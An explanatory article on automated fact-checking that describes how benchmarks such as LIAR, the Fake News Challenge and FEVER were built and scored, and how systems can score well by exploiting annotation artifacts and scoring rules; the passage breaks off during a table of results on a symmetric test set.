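# Automated fact-checking: what FEVER-style benchmarks measure and how far they reflect real misinformation

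## What automated fact-checking is and how it is tested

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to judge whether a claim is true. A system takes a claim, such as "Crimea was part of Russia until 1954", searches for evidence and returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. It imitates a branch of journalism in which fact-checkers at organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain pick out politicians' statements or viral posts, look up the sources and publish a ruling. Checking a single claim can take from under an hour to a few days, according to Thorne and Vlachos (2018), in *Automated Fact Checking*, and people make claims much faster than fact-checkers can check them.

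The European Commission defines disinformation as false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive, or for economic or political gain, and misinformation as false or misleading content that people share without meaning harm. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) gives an example from PolitiFact, in which more than 115,000 social media users shared a story that newly elected Republican senators had pledged to abolish food stamps. The story came from a website that quietly described itself as satire. People who shared it because they believed it were spreading misinformation. If a rival campaign had made up the same story to win votes, it would have been disinformation, but a fact-check would read the same. For this reason, Thorne and Vlachos, who treat disinformation as the deliberate kind of misinformation, hold that fact-checking can detect misinformation but cannot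 tell whether it is disinformation.

### From a claim to a verdict

Fact-checking begins with choosing a claim to check. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) gives the usual criterion as whether the public would want to know if the claim is true. By that standard, "over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" is worth checking and "water is wet" is not. Some researchers prefer a less subjective criterion, whether evidence could settle the claim. "I woke up at 7 am today" fails because nobody can collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful" fails because it is an opinion. Researchers often treat choosing claims as a separate problem, so most of the tests described below supply the claim.

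One such claim is "52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas". It comes from AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims that journalists have checked. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) ran two systems on this claim, DEFAME and SkillCheck. Both use a large language model to plan searches and assess the results. SkillCheck adds to DEFAME a set of written procedures distilled from the fact-checking guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse.

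The next step is retrieval, the search for evidence. The claim contains the word "current", so a system has to know when someone made it. DEFAME turned the claim into queries such as "Nigeria urbanization rate 2020 World Bank". The sources it found put the urban share at 53 to 54%, including an estimate of 53.52% for 2022. SkillCheck ran more queries and directed them to official bodies such as Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics. It found the same 2022 estimate, along with an October 2020 speech in which President Buhari gave the 52% figure without a source.

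The system then has to compare the claim with the evidence. Researchers usually treat this as natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the evidence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" contradicts the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", since an island in Hawaii is not in Fiji. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) use this example in *FEVER* to show that a system also has to find the refuting sentence, even though the word "Hawaiian" appears nowhere in the claim. In ordinary natural language inference, both texts are given.

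The verdict is "supported" if the evidence implies the claim, "refuted" if the evidence contradicts it, and "not enough information" otherwise. Guo and colleagues recommend "supported" and "refuted" over "true" and "false" because systems mostly don't check whether their sources are reliable. If the encyclopedia is wrong, a system can correctly label a claim "supported" even though the claim is false.

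The two systems disagreed on the Nigerian claim. DEFAME treated 53.52% in 2022 as close enough to 52% in 2020 and returned "supported", which matches the verdict in the dataset. SkillCheck required a direct statistic for 2020, found none and returned "not enough information". Chen and colleagues count this as an error, though they call the decision reasonable and perhaps too conservative. SkillCheck's answer seems understandable, since careful people could also disagree about how close the numbers have to be.

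Readers can see what the two systems disagreed about only because each gave a justification, an account of how the evidence led to its verdict. Fact-checkers need justifications to persuade their readers. Guo and colleagues consider a bare list of sources a weak substitute because it leaves out the assumptions and the reasoning (here, the assumption that two years and a point and a half make no difference). They also judge the quality of a justification separately from whether the verdict is correct. A good justification faithfully describes how the system reached its answer, even when the answer is wrong.

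Stripped of the choice of claim and of the justification, what remains is the retrieve-then-verify pipeline, on which most of the field's systems and tests rest. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, define it in two steps:

1. Given a claim *c* and a collection of documents *D*, retrieve the *K* documents in *D* that are most relevant to *c*.
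2. Given *c* and those *K* documents, predict the verdict: supported, refuted or not enough information.

The simplest retrieval methods rank documents by the words they share with the claim, giving more weight to rare words. Later methods compare numerical representations of meaning, so a document can rank high without sharing the claim's words. Systems such as DEFAME run the pipeline as a loop, in which the model uses the evidence found so far to determine whether to search again.

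Mistakes in finding evidence carry over into the verdict, because a model can't reason its way to a verdict from documents that don't bear on the claim. Chen and colleagues report that language-model systems that search for their own evidence give the right verdict on 54.2 to 72.8% of claims, while systems given the evidence that human annotators recorded for each claim (gold evidence) do so on more than 81.6%. A test that supplies the evidence therefore leaves out much of the difficulty.

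### Benchmarks and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers and a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems on equal terms. Developers usually fit a system to a training set and then measure it on a separate test set, which the system must not have seen because it could then score well by memorizing the answers. Wang's dataset LIAR, for example, has 10,269 statements for training, 1,284 for tuning and 1,283 for testing.

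Keeping training and test data separate takes some care. In the Fake News Challenge, a 2017 contest, teams built their systems on one set of data and received the test data only on 1 June (MediaShift, 2017). The organisers also kept topics, headlines and articles from appearing in both sets. But the underlying data came from a public project, so a team could in principle have looked up the answers. The organisers wrote 266 additional test items to guard against that.

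The plainest score is accuracy, the share of claims with the right verdict. Its weakness shows when one verdict is much commoner than the others. Imagine a test set of 100 claims and a system that never answers "not enough information":

| Correct verdict | Claims with this verdict | Times the system gave it | Times it was right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 70 | 85 | 65 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
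| Supported | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Not enough information | 10 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy here is 75%, since the system judged 65 refuted claims and 10 supported claims correctly out of 100. Precision for a given verdict is the share of the system's answers with that verdict that are correct. It answered "refuted" 85 times and was right 65 times, so its precision for that verdict is 0.76. Recall is the share of the claims belonging under a verdict that the system identified, here 65 of the 70 refuted claims, or 0.93. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the verdicts, here 0.47. The system missed all ten claims that lacked sufficient evidence, and they count as much in that average as the seventy refuted ones.

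Gaps of this size occur in practice. The most accurate system that Chen and colleagues tested on AVeriTeC gave the right verdict on 76.9% of claims but had a macro-F1 of 47.7%. Accuracy alone doesn't show how badly the system did on some of the verdicts.

The choice of score can change which system wins. In the Fake News Challenge, systems read a headline and an article and decided whether the article agreed with the headline, disagreed with it, discussed it without taking a side, or was unrelated. A system earned a quarter of a point for telling related pairs from unrelated ones and, for related pairs, another three quarters for the right stance. The best systems separated related from unrelated pairs almost perfectly, and most related pairs fell under "discusses". *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues, 2018) shows that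 a system that separated the pairs correctly and then answered "discusses" for every related one would have scored 0.833, above the winner's 0.820, without recognising any disagreements. Its macro-F1 would have been 0.444, against 0.582 for the winner and 0.604 for the second-placed team.

They also had five people label 200 of the pairs. On the related pairs alone, agreement among the five was only 0.218, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A benchmark's answers are human judgements, so when people disagree this much, nobody should expect a system to score near 100%.

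### Datasets before FEVER

*Fact Checking* (Vlachos and Riedel, 2014) set up the task for researchers in language processing. Vlachos and Riedel examined 221 statements that PolitiFact and the British broadcaster Channel 4 had checked, and kept 106. (Later papers cite either number.) They dropped statements about causes or the future, and those whose verdict rested on sources that were not online. They also left out the journalists' written analyses, because the tone gave the verdict away. Systems had to predict only the verdict, on a five-point scale from true to false, because verdicts can be scored automatically and nobody could specify a single correct analysis.

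Even in this small collection, the claims vary widely in difficulty. The claim about Crimea could be settled from Wikipedia. The British chancellor George Osborne's claim that "real household disposable income is rising" was rated "half true" because income was up or down depending on which periods one compared. The evidence for such verdicts was in spreadsheets, statistical tables and PDF reports, and the collection did not record which part of a document mattered. Its 106 examples are also far too few to train a system on.

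Wang's LIAR dataset solved the problem of size, with 12,836 statements from PolitiFact and six verdicts, the lowest being "pants on fire". But it has no evidence in a form that a program could search, so Wang's systems predicted the verdict from the wording of the statement and from facts about the speaker, such as party and job. Vlachos and Riedel had warned that this approach was unlikely to work, because statements do not contain the knowledge needed to check them. The results support this warning. Always guessing the most common verdict gave an accuracy of 0.208 on the test set, the best system that used only the wording reached 0.270, and adding all the facts about the speaker raised this to 0.274.

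One of Wang's examples shows why. When Donald Trump announced his candidacy for president in June 2015, he said of gross domestic product that "it's never below zero". *Donald Trump gets claim about U.S. GDP doubly wrong* (Jacobson, 2015), a PolitiFact fact-check, found that growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years. Those figures are in the government's statistics and can't be worked out from the wording of the claim.

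The Fake News Challenge did include evidence. Its organisers, Dean Pomerleau and Delip Rao, considered labelling stories as true or false "virtually impossible" with the methods of the time, partly because so little labelled data existed and partly because people would dispute any truth labels. The Register's *Humanity needs you... to build an AI bot that can finger rotten* (2017) explains that they chose stance as a first step. A later system could provisionally mark a claim false if several credible outlets ran stories that disagreed with it. Fifty teams took part, but the data covered only 300 claims and about 2,600 articles. Every headline came paired with an article, so the teams' systems never had to search for evidence.

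In the HeroX challenge of 2016, run with Full Fact, systems had to find their own sources. It had 90 claims, and people judged the answers one by one, which Thorne and Vlachos point out is hard to do on a larger scale. By 2017, researchers could work with thousands of claims without usable evidence, articles already matched to claims, or a search for evidence on fewer than a hundred claims with human judges. Nobody had a way to test the search for evidence on thousands of claims and score the results automatically.

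FEVER, released in 2018, contains 185,445 claims. For each claim that Wikipedia supports or refutes, it records the sentences that serve as evidence, so a program can score both a system's verdict and the evidence it finds. To achieve this, its makers gave up using claims that people had already made in public. Annotators wrote FEVER's claims, starting from sentences in Wikipedia, whereas the claims in LIAR and in Vlachos and Riedel's collection came from politicians, campaign adverts and social media posts. Systems have since improved a great deal on FEVER and its successors, but Usmanova and colleagues argue that benchmark rank is not the ultimate test, because a system in use will meet claims from fields that nobody can predict. This leaves open whether a high score shows that a system can check the claims that mislead people.

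## How FEVER was built and what its score counts

Researchers at the University of Sheffield and Amazon built FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) with 50 annotators, in two stages. Annotators first wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences. In a separate second stage, annotators looked for evidence on each claim and gave it a verdict. They knew which page the claim came from but not which sentence, so they had to find the evidence themselves.

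### Writing the claims

Thorne and colleagues started from a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. They took 5,000 pages from a list of the most visited ones and added the pages these linked to, for a total of about 50,000. They used only the introduction of each page. Annotators were given a random sentence from an introduction and wrote single-fact claims about the page's subject.

Annotators who could use only the source sentence would write near copies of it, which a system could check by matching words. If they could use anything they knew, many of their claims would be impossible to check in Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues compromised by giving annotators a "dictionary" of the terms linked in the sentence, with the opening sentence of each linked page. For example, one source sentence lists the countries that border India, and the dictionary entry for China called it the world's most populous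 country. An annotator could therefore write that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country, and a system has to combine the two facts to check it.

The annotators then altered their claims in six ways. The guidelines illustrate these with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

| Alteration | Altered claim | If Obama did tour the UK, the altered claim is |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | true |
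| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before | false |
| Swap in something similar | Barack Obama visited France | undecided |
| Swap in something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | undecided |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London | undecided |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU | true |

Negation is the only alteration that guarantees a false claim. Changing "the UK" to "France" in a claim about where Obama visited, for example, produces another true claim, since he visited France too. Annotators therefore had to label every claim, altered or not.

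Negation also gave the most trouble. In trials, most annotators struggled to do more than add the word "not", so Thorne and colleagues changed the interface to highlight "not" and discourage it. (Whether the wording of the finished claims still gives away the verdict is something other researchers later tested.)

The resulting claims are short, averaging 9.4 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The guidelines ruled out pronouns and cautious phrases such as "might be" or "it is reported that", and the annotators later agreed with the organisers to treat words like "many" and "famous" as ambiguous. They also agreed to flag claims about death, recent large disasters, or controversial religious or social matters. Avoiding these topics is understandable when building a dataset, but they attract a lot of rumours.

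### Labelling the claims

A labeller saw the claim alongside the introduction of its main Wikipedia page and the introductions of the pages linked from there, and could add any other Wikipedia page. Thorne and colleagues advised spending no more than two or three minutes on each claim. The labeller picked out sentences and judged whether those sentences alone gave strong reason to believe the claim (supported) or to disbelieve it (refuted). The label "not enough information" was for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle. This is hard to establish in three minutes, which caused problems later.

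The labeller recorded evidence as sets of sentences. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots of 1992 happened in America's most populous county needs two sentences, one from the page about the riots that places them in Los Angeles County and one from the page about the county that calls it the most populous in the country. The gold evidence is a set containing both. About 17% of claims need more than one sentence, and about 12% need sentences from more than one page. A claim can also have several alternative sets, any one of which is enough.

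FEVER's labelling is meant to be cautious. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information", even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. To refute the claim, annotators needed something more explicit, such as a sentence saying that Canada had denied her citizenship. A sentence giving a different birthplace is enough to refute a claim about where someone was born, because a person has only one. The rule is consistent, but it means that "not enough information" covers some claims that an ordinary reader would call wrong.

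Thorne and colleagues checked how consistent the labels were by having five annotators label each of 7,506 claims. Agreement was 0.6841 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators on a well-known natural language inference dataset reached 0.7, but they were given the evidence, while FEVER's annotators had to find it. FEVER's verdicts are therefore fairly reliable for a task of this difficulty, though well short of unanimous.

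The evidence is less complete. For 1% of the data, expert annotators with no suggested time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could count as evidence. Measured against their collection, the ordinary annotators had a precision of 95.42% and a recall of 72.36%, so what they marked was nearly always good evidence, but they missed more than a quarter of what the experts found. Many of these omissions are harmless. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34 sentences, mostly film credits, and checking the claim doesn't require all of them. A missing sentence matters only when a system returns it and none of the ones annotators marked.

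Thorne and colleagues also checked 227 examples themselves and found 91.2% of them correct. Only four had the wrong verdict. Most of the other errors were evidence that did not quite establish the verdict.

The finished dataset has 185,445 claims, of which 145,449 are in the training set. The training set is unbalanced, with 80,035 supported claims and 29,775 refuted ones. The development and test sets have equal numbers of claims for each verdict. All claims written from the same Wikipedia page are in the same set.

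### The FEVER score

A system has to return a verdict and, for "supported" and "refuted", the sentences it relied on. For *N* claims, the FEVER score is

FEVER score = (1/*N*) × Σ *v*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

where the sum runs over the claims and

- *v*ᵢ is 1 if the system's verdict on claim *i* is correct, and 0 otherwise;
- *e*ᵢ is 1 if the correct verdict is "not enough information", or if the first five sentences that the system returned contain every sentence of at least one gold evidence set for claim *i*, and 0 otherwise.

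Ordinary accuracy is the same formula without *e*ᵢ, so the FEVER score can never be higher than accuracy.

Here is how it works on six invented claims about an invented composer, Ida Holm:

| Claim | Correct verdict | Gold evidence | System's verdict | Evidence the system returned | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a composer | Supported | "Holm was a composer" or "Holm composed four operas" | Supported | The sentence about the operas and four irrelevant ones | 1 |
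| She was born in Norway's largest city | Supported | "Holm was born in Oslo" and "Oslo is Norway's largest city" | Supported | Only the sentence about her birth | 0 |
| She never performed abroad | Refuted | "Holm toured Germany in 1931" | Refuted | "Her 1934 concert in Paris sold out" | 0 |
| She died in 1950 | Refuted | "Holm died in 1962" | Refuted | The right sentence, in sixth place | 0 |
| She owned a dog | Not enough information | None | Not enough information | Five irrelevant sentences | 1 |
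| She disliked jazz | Not enough information | None | Refuted | Five irrelevant sentences | 0 |

The system gave the right verdict on five of the six claims, so its accuracy is 83.3%, but its FEVER score is 2/6, or 33.3%. The lost point on her birthplace seems fair, because the system never showed that Oslo is the largest city. The lost point on performing abroad seems unfair, because the sentence about the Paris concert refutes the claim and earned no credit only because no annotator had marked it.

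A program that answers "not enough information" to every claim without searching for anything also scores 33.3%, because it gets the last two claims right and needs no evidence for them. The same is true on the blind test set, whose answers the organisers kept hidden. It has 6,666 claims for each verdict, so the program would score 6,666/19,998. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives 33.33% as the score for this strategy. A FEVER score of 33% therefore takes no fact-checking ability, so the baseline for judging other scores is 33%, not zero.

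According to the notes that accompany FEVER's scoring program, the program enforces the five-sentence limit by dropping any sentences after the fifth, without penalty. It doesn't penalize irrelevant sentences among the first five either. A system built to score well will therefore always submit five sentences, even when it needs fewer, and a fact-checker reading its output would have to work out which ones matter.

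Because the score combines verdicts with evidence, it can rise a lot while the verdicts barely change. Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, measured this on FEVEROUS, a 2021 successor to FEVER that adds tables and lists as evidence and has a similar score. They gave four trained models evidence from a better published system than the one used before. The average score rose by 9.61 points, but accuracy rose by only 1.96. When they kept the old verdicts and changed only the evidence handed to the scoring program, the score still rose by 7.92 points. Finding better evidence is an improvement, but a ten-point gain in the score does not mean that a system gets ten more claims in every hundred right.

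FEVEROUS also requires evidence for "not enough information", so answering that to everything no longer earns a third of the points.

### The first baseline

To show how hard the task was, Thorne and colleagues built a simple system. It picked the five Wikipedia pages whose distinctive words best matched those in the claim, then the five most similar sentences on those pages. A neural network classified the sentences as supporting the claim, refuting it or doing neither. On the test set, the system got 50.91% of verdicts right. With the evidence requirement, it scored 31.87%, a little below what it would have scored by answering "not enough information" every time.

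Most of the errors came from the search for evidence. On the development set, the five pages the system chose contained complete evidence for 55.30% of the claims that needed it, and the five sentences it chose did so for 44.22%. When Thorne and colleagues gave the network the gold evidence, its accuracy was 80.82% or 88.00%, depending on how they trained it.

FEVER records no evidence for claims labelled "not enough information", so the network had no examples of insufficient evidence to learn from. Thorne and colleagues substituted either a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia or a sentence from the page that best matched the claim. Training on random sentences gave the 88.00%, but in the full system it scored only 23.53% on the development set, against 32.57% for training on sentences from matching pages. Random sentences have nothing to do with the claim, so the network probably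 learned to spot irrelevance. In the full system it was given sentences that were on the right subject but didn't settle the question, and it tended to label these "supported" or "refuted". Recent language models still have trouble telling related evidence from sufficient evidence.

Thorne and colleagues also went through 961 of the baseline's failures by hand:

- In 58.27% of them, the system had found no correct evidence.
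- In 28.51%, the verdict was right but the evidence did not meet the requirements.
- In 13.84%, the system had found suitable evidence and the network misjudged it.
- In 21.85%, the system had found new evidence that the annotators had not marked.

These groups overlap, so they don't add up to 100%. The last figure matters for how to read the score itself. In about a fifth of the failures, the system had found evidence that was missing from the gold set, which is roughly what one would expect given that the annotators' recall was 72.36%. Thorne and colleagues knew the gold set was incomplete when they released the dataset. They described the annotations as useful for automatic scoring during development, but for a more reliable evaluation they recommended having people judge the sentences that systems return and annotators hadn't marked.

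### The 2018 competition

In July 2018 the organisers ran a shared task on the blind test set. Twenty-three teams took part, and 19 of them beat the baseline, which scored 27.45% on these claims. The table gives the top four teams, the baseline, and the do-nothing strategy, with all figures in per cent:

| System | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
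| UNC-NLP | 42.27 | 70.91 | 68.21 | 64.21 |
| UCL Machine Reading Group | 22.16 | 82.84 | 67.62 | 62.52 |
| Athene UKP TU Darmstadt | 23.61 | 85.19 | 65.46 | 61.58 |
| Papelo | 92.18 | 50.02 | 61.08 | 57.36 |
| Baseline | 11.28 | 47.87 | 48.84 | 27.45 |
| "Not enough information" for every claim | – | 0 | 33.33 | 33.33 |

Eight of the 23 teams finished below the do-nothing strategy, including some whose accuracy was above 50%. More than nine in ten of the sentences returned by one team, Papelo, were gold evidence, compared with about four in ten for the winner and two in ten for the teams in second and third place. A journalist reading the evidence might well have preferred Papelo. But precision doesn't affect the FEVER score, and Papelo came fourth because it found complete evidence for only half of the claims that needed it.

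The winning team, from the University of North Carolina, matched words in the claim to page titles, used neural networks to choose sentences and predict the verdict, and ranked candidate pages partly by page views. Page views helped because the claims came from the most visited pages. In an earlier version of their report, Thorne and colleagues remark that the method "cleverly exploits a bias in the dataset", but they leave this out of the final version. Ranking by page views would mislead a system checking a rumour about an obscure local official.

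After the competition, volunteers from the teams and three of the organisers checked some of the evidence that systems had returned but annotators had not marked. They sampled from the 18,846 claims that at least one system had got wrong, favouring those that many systems had missed. When Thorne and colleagues reported on the competition, the volunteers and organisers had covered 618 claims. They had found 308 new sets of evidence for claims already labelled "supported" or "refuted". They had also found 87 claims labelled "not enough information" that should have been labelled "supported" (44) or "refuted" (43). Only three claims had been wrongly labelled "supported" or "refuted".

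This sample was not random. It came from claims that many systems fail, where labeling mistakes are more likely, so it doesn't show that one in seven of FEVER's labels is wrong. The direction of the errors still makes sense, because an annotator needs to find only one good sentence to mark a claim as supported, but "not enough information" is correct only if no such sentence exists anywhere in Wikipedia, and the annotator has just a few minutes to look. On those 87 claims, a system that found the evidence and gave the correct verdict lost the point, while one that answered "not enough information" got it.

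### Where FEVER stands now

The 2018 scores and baseline are outdated, as they come from before large pretrained language models became the standard starting point for such systems. DeHaven and Scott (2023), in *BEVERS*, list the systems that followed, all scored on the same blind test set, from 69.66% for a 2020 system to 76.82% for the best one published before theirs. Their own system reached 77.70%, the highest score at the time. It used the familiar steps of finding pages, picking sentences and predicting a verdict, and they attribute its success mainly to careful tuning of each step.

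The biggest change since 2018 is in the search for evidence. On the development set, the five sentences chosen by BEVERS had a recall of 94.41%, compared with about 44% for the first baseline. As a result, the FEVER score is now nearly as high as accuracy. On the blind test set, the evidence requirement took 21 points off the baseline's accuracy, 4 off the 2018 winner's, and only 2.5 off BEVERS's 80.24%. Nearly all the points BEVERS still misses are due to wrong verdicts, which it gives on about one claim in five. Some of these will be errors in the labels, but we can't tell how many from the score alone.

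A system can also do very well without combining sentences. Schmaltz and Beam (2020), in *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification*, found that around 88% of the training claims have an evidence set of a single sentence. One version of BEVERS judged each sentence separately, so it could not have handled the Rodney King claim by reasoning across pages. It scored 76.09%, less than a point below the version of the same size that could read all five sentences together. Claims that need several steps most resemble real fact-checking, but they make up too little of FEVER to affect the score much.

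Chen and Li tested two recent language models with eight billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, on 2,000 claims from the development set. Neither had been trained for the task. The best FEVER scores were 48.55% for Qwen3 and 39.98% for Llama 3.1, well below the 2018 winner's. Giving the models more evidence to read lowered the scores slightly, to 46.73% and 37.25%.

That doesn't mean fact-checking software has gotten worse, since these are small models and Chen and Li had them answer immediately, without reasoning first. They also lacked the 145,449 training examples that BEVERS had, which show how FEVER's annotators assign labels. A model that has never seen those examples has no particular reason to label "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information". Part of what a specially trained system learns is probably these labeling conventions, which are useful only for scoring well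 on FEVER.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on 100 FEVER claims, giving each model the same evidence from passages that the annotators had marked. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 85%. They also tested a complete system built on a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. It got 81 of the 100 verdicts right when it could search only the marked passages, and 62 when it had to search the whole 2017 Wikipedia.

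Most of this drop seems to come from how the model judged the evidence, not from the search. On the 66 claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, the system got 57 right with the small collection and 56 with the full one. Almost the entire loss was on the 34 claims labelled "not enough information", where it went from 24 right to 6. For many of these claims, the small collection had nothing on the subject, so it was easy to conclude that there was not enough information. The full Wikipedia does have pages on the subject, and the model nearly always treated them as enough to decide the claim. The 2018 baseline also mistook related evidence for sufficient evidence. A few of the 28 misses, however, could be correct verdicts that the original annotators overlooked. The exact figures are only a rough guide, because there were so few claims and the researchers had used all of them while building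 the system.

Larger models may not need evidence to do well on FEVER. In *ContextClaim* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o distinguished supported FEVER claims from refuted ones with 88.70% accuracy when it saw only the claim, and 89.34% when it also saw a summary of relevant Wikipedia pages. These results aren't comparable with the scores above, because the test left out claims labelled "not enough information". But if a model can do this well without evidence, perhaps because it has memorised much of Wikipedia, FEVER is no longer a good test of whether it can find and use evidence.

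Researchers such as Pavlíček and colleagues still use FEVER to break systems into parts and see which step fails, and its large training set and marked sentences suit that purpose. But it is outdated as a contest. The workshop that grew out of FEVER still carries its name, but *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used AVeriTeC's journalist-checked claims instead.

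### What its makers claimed for it

A FEVER verdict is relative to Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not think Wikipedia was the only source worth consulting. They told the people writing claims that some of the extracted text might be inaccurate, but that it was "not your job to fact check the information". In five cases in the error analysis, the system's evidence contradicted the gold evidence, either because people or things with similar names were mixed up or because Wikipedia was inconsistent. For example, one page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another ranked it 42nd.

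The 2018 FEVER paper predicts that systems developed on the dataset will also work on other textual sources. If so, the choice of Wikipedia would matter much less. That is a reasonable hope, since seeing that a sentence contradicts a claim takes much the same skill whether the sentence comes from an encyclopedia or a newspaper. But the paper doesn't test this, and every score it reports is for claims written from Wikipedia and checked against Wikipedia.

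## What a system can score without reading the evidence

Whether a system trained on FEVER could also check claims against newspapers depends on whether it has learned to compare claims with evidence. One way to test this is to withhold the evidence, as Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) did in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*. They trained BERT on FEVER's claims and verdicts alone. BERT is a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text, including Wikipedia. This claim-only model gave the right verdict on 61.7% of the development claims, compared with 33.3% for guessing. One of the original FEVER baselines, which did read evidence, got 52.1%. NSMN, the verdict model of the team that won the 2018 competition, got 69.7%, eight points more than the claim-only model.

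The evidence requirement in the FEVER score only partly prevents systems from scoring well without reading the evidence. A claim-only model on its own would earn points only for claims labelled "not enough information". But the scoring program checks whether the right sentences are among the five submitted, not whether the verdict was based on them. A claim-only model could therefore be paired with the sentences that BEVERS finds, which contain complete evidence for about 94% of the claims that need it. If the errors of the two were unrelated, the combination would score about 59%, enough for fourth place in 2018.

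### Traces of the altering

The cause is how annotators made false claims. Many false claims in FEVER are true ones with a negation added, because negation was the only alteration sure to make a true claim false. Thorne and colleagues had tried to discourage the word "not", and the annotators seem to have turned to other phrases with the same effect, such as "failed to", "refused to" and "yet to". Supported claims contain weaker cues. "At least" and "person who" are common in them, as one would expect when annotators make true claims more general.

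To find these give-away phrases, Schuster and colleagues scored every pair of neighbouring words *w* against every verdict *l* by local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × log( *p*(*l*|*w*) / *p*(*l*) )

Here *p*(*l*|*w*) is the share of the pair's occurrences that fall in claims with verdict *l*, *p*(*l*) is how common that verdict is overall, and *p*(*w*, *l*) is the share of all word pairs in the dataset that are this pair in a claim with this verdict. For "did not" and "refuted" the calculation goes roughly like this:

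1. In the training set, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, so *p*(*l*|*w*) = 0.83.
2. Refuted claims make up 29,775 of the 145,449 training claims, so *p*(*l*) is about 0.205.
3. The ratio is 4.05, and its natural logarithm is 1.40. "Did not" makes a refuted verdict about four times as likely as it would otherwise be.
4. Schuster and colleagues report an LMI of 0.001478. Dividing by 1.40 gives a *p*(*w*, *l*) of about 0.00106, so about one word pair in 950 is a "did not" in a refuted claim.

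The first factor keeps rare phrases from topping the list, which is useful because a model gains little from a cue that almost never appears. A pair that occurred once in a million, always in a refuted claim, would have a higher ratio than "did not", but its LMI would be more than 900 times smaller.

The phrases that rank high in the training set are just as telling in the development set:

| Phrase | LMI for "refuted" in training (millionths) | Share refuted, training | Share refuted, development |
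|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 638 | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 613 | 88% | 96% |
| unable to | 369 | 88% | 95% |

Keeping all claims from one Wikipedia page in the same set does not remove the habits of phrasing that the sets share, because annotators following the same instructions wrote the claims in both. Schuster and colleagues estimate that such phrasing could reveal the label of 34.3% of the refuted claims in the development set, 32.8% of the supported ones and 16.2% of those with not enough information.

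BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so its 61.7% might instead reflect knowledge of which claims were true. To separate the effect of knowledge from that of wording, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only network twice. One version used GloVe word vectors, lists of numbers computed from a large body of text that carry some knowledge of the world (the vectors for related words lie close together). The other started from random numbers. The first version got 57.3% of verdicts right and the second 54.1%. The first beat chance by 24 points and the second, without the outside knowledge, by nearly 21, so most of the network's success came from wording. The test can't show whether the further four points that BERT gained came from knowledge or from greater sensitivity to phrasing.

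### Four pairs from one

Schuster and colleagues then built a test on which such cues are worthless. They took a claim with its evidence and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that state the opposite fact. Crossing the two claims with the two pieces of evidence gives four pairs, shown here with the evidence reworded:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | Johnson spent 13 seasons as a Lakers point guard | Refuted | FEVER |
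| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | The Giants were Johnson's only team | Refuted | New |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | The Giants were Johnson's only team | Supported | Crossed |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | Johnson spent 13 seasons as a Lakers point guard | Supported | Crossed |

The symmetric test set has 956 claim-evidence pairs, built from 239 originals. Each claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, and so does each piece of evidence, so a model that looks at only one of the two can't get more than half of the pairs right. Two people who labelled a sample of 285 pairs agreed with the intended verdicts 94% of the time, so the pairs are not confusing to human readers.

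They were hard for the models. The table gives accuracy in per cent on supported and refuted claims, before and after a repair to the training data:

| Model | FEVER development set | New pairs | FEVER, after reweighting | New pairs, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 | – | – |
| ESIM (an older network) | 80.8 | 55.9 | 76.0 | 59.3 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | 84.6 | 61.6 |

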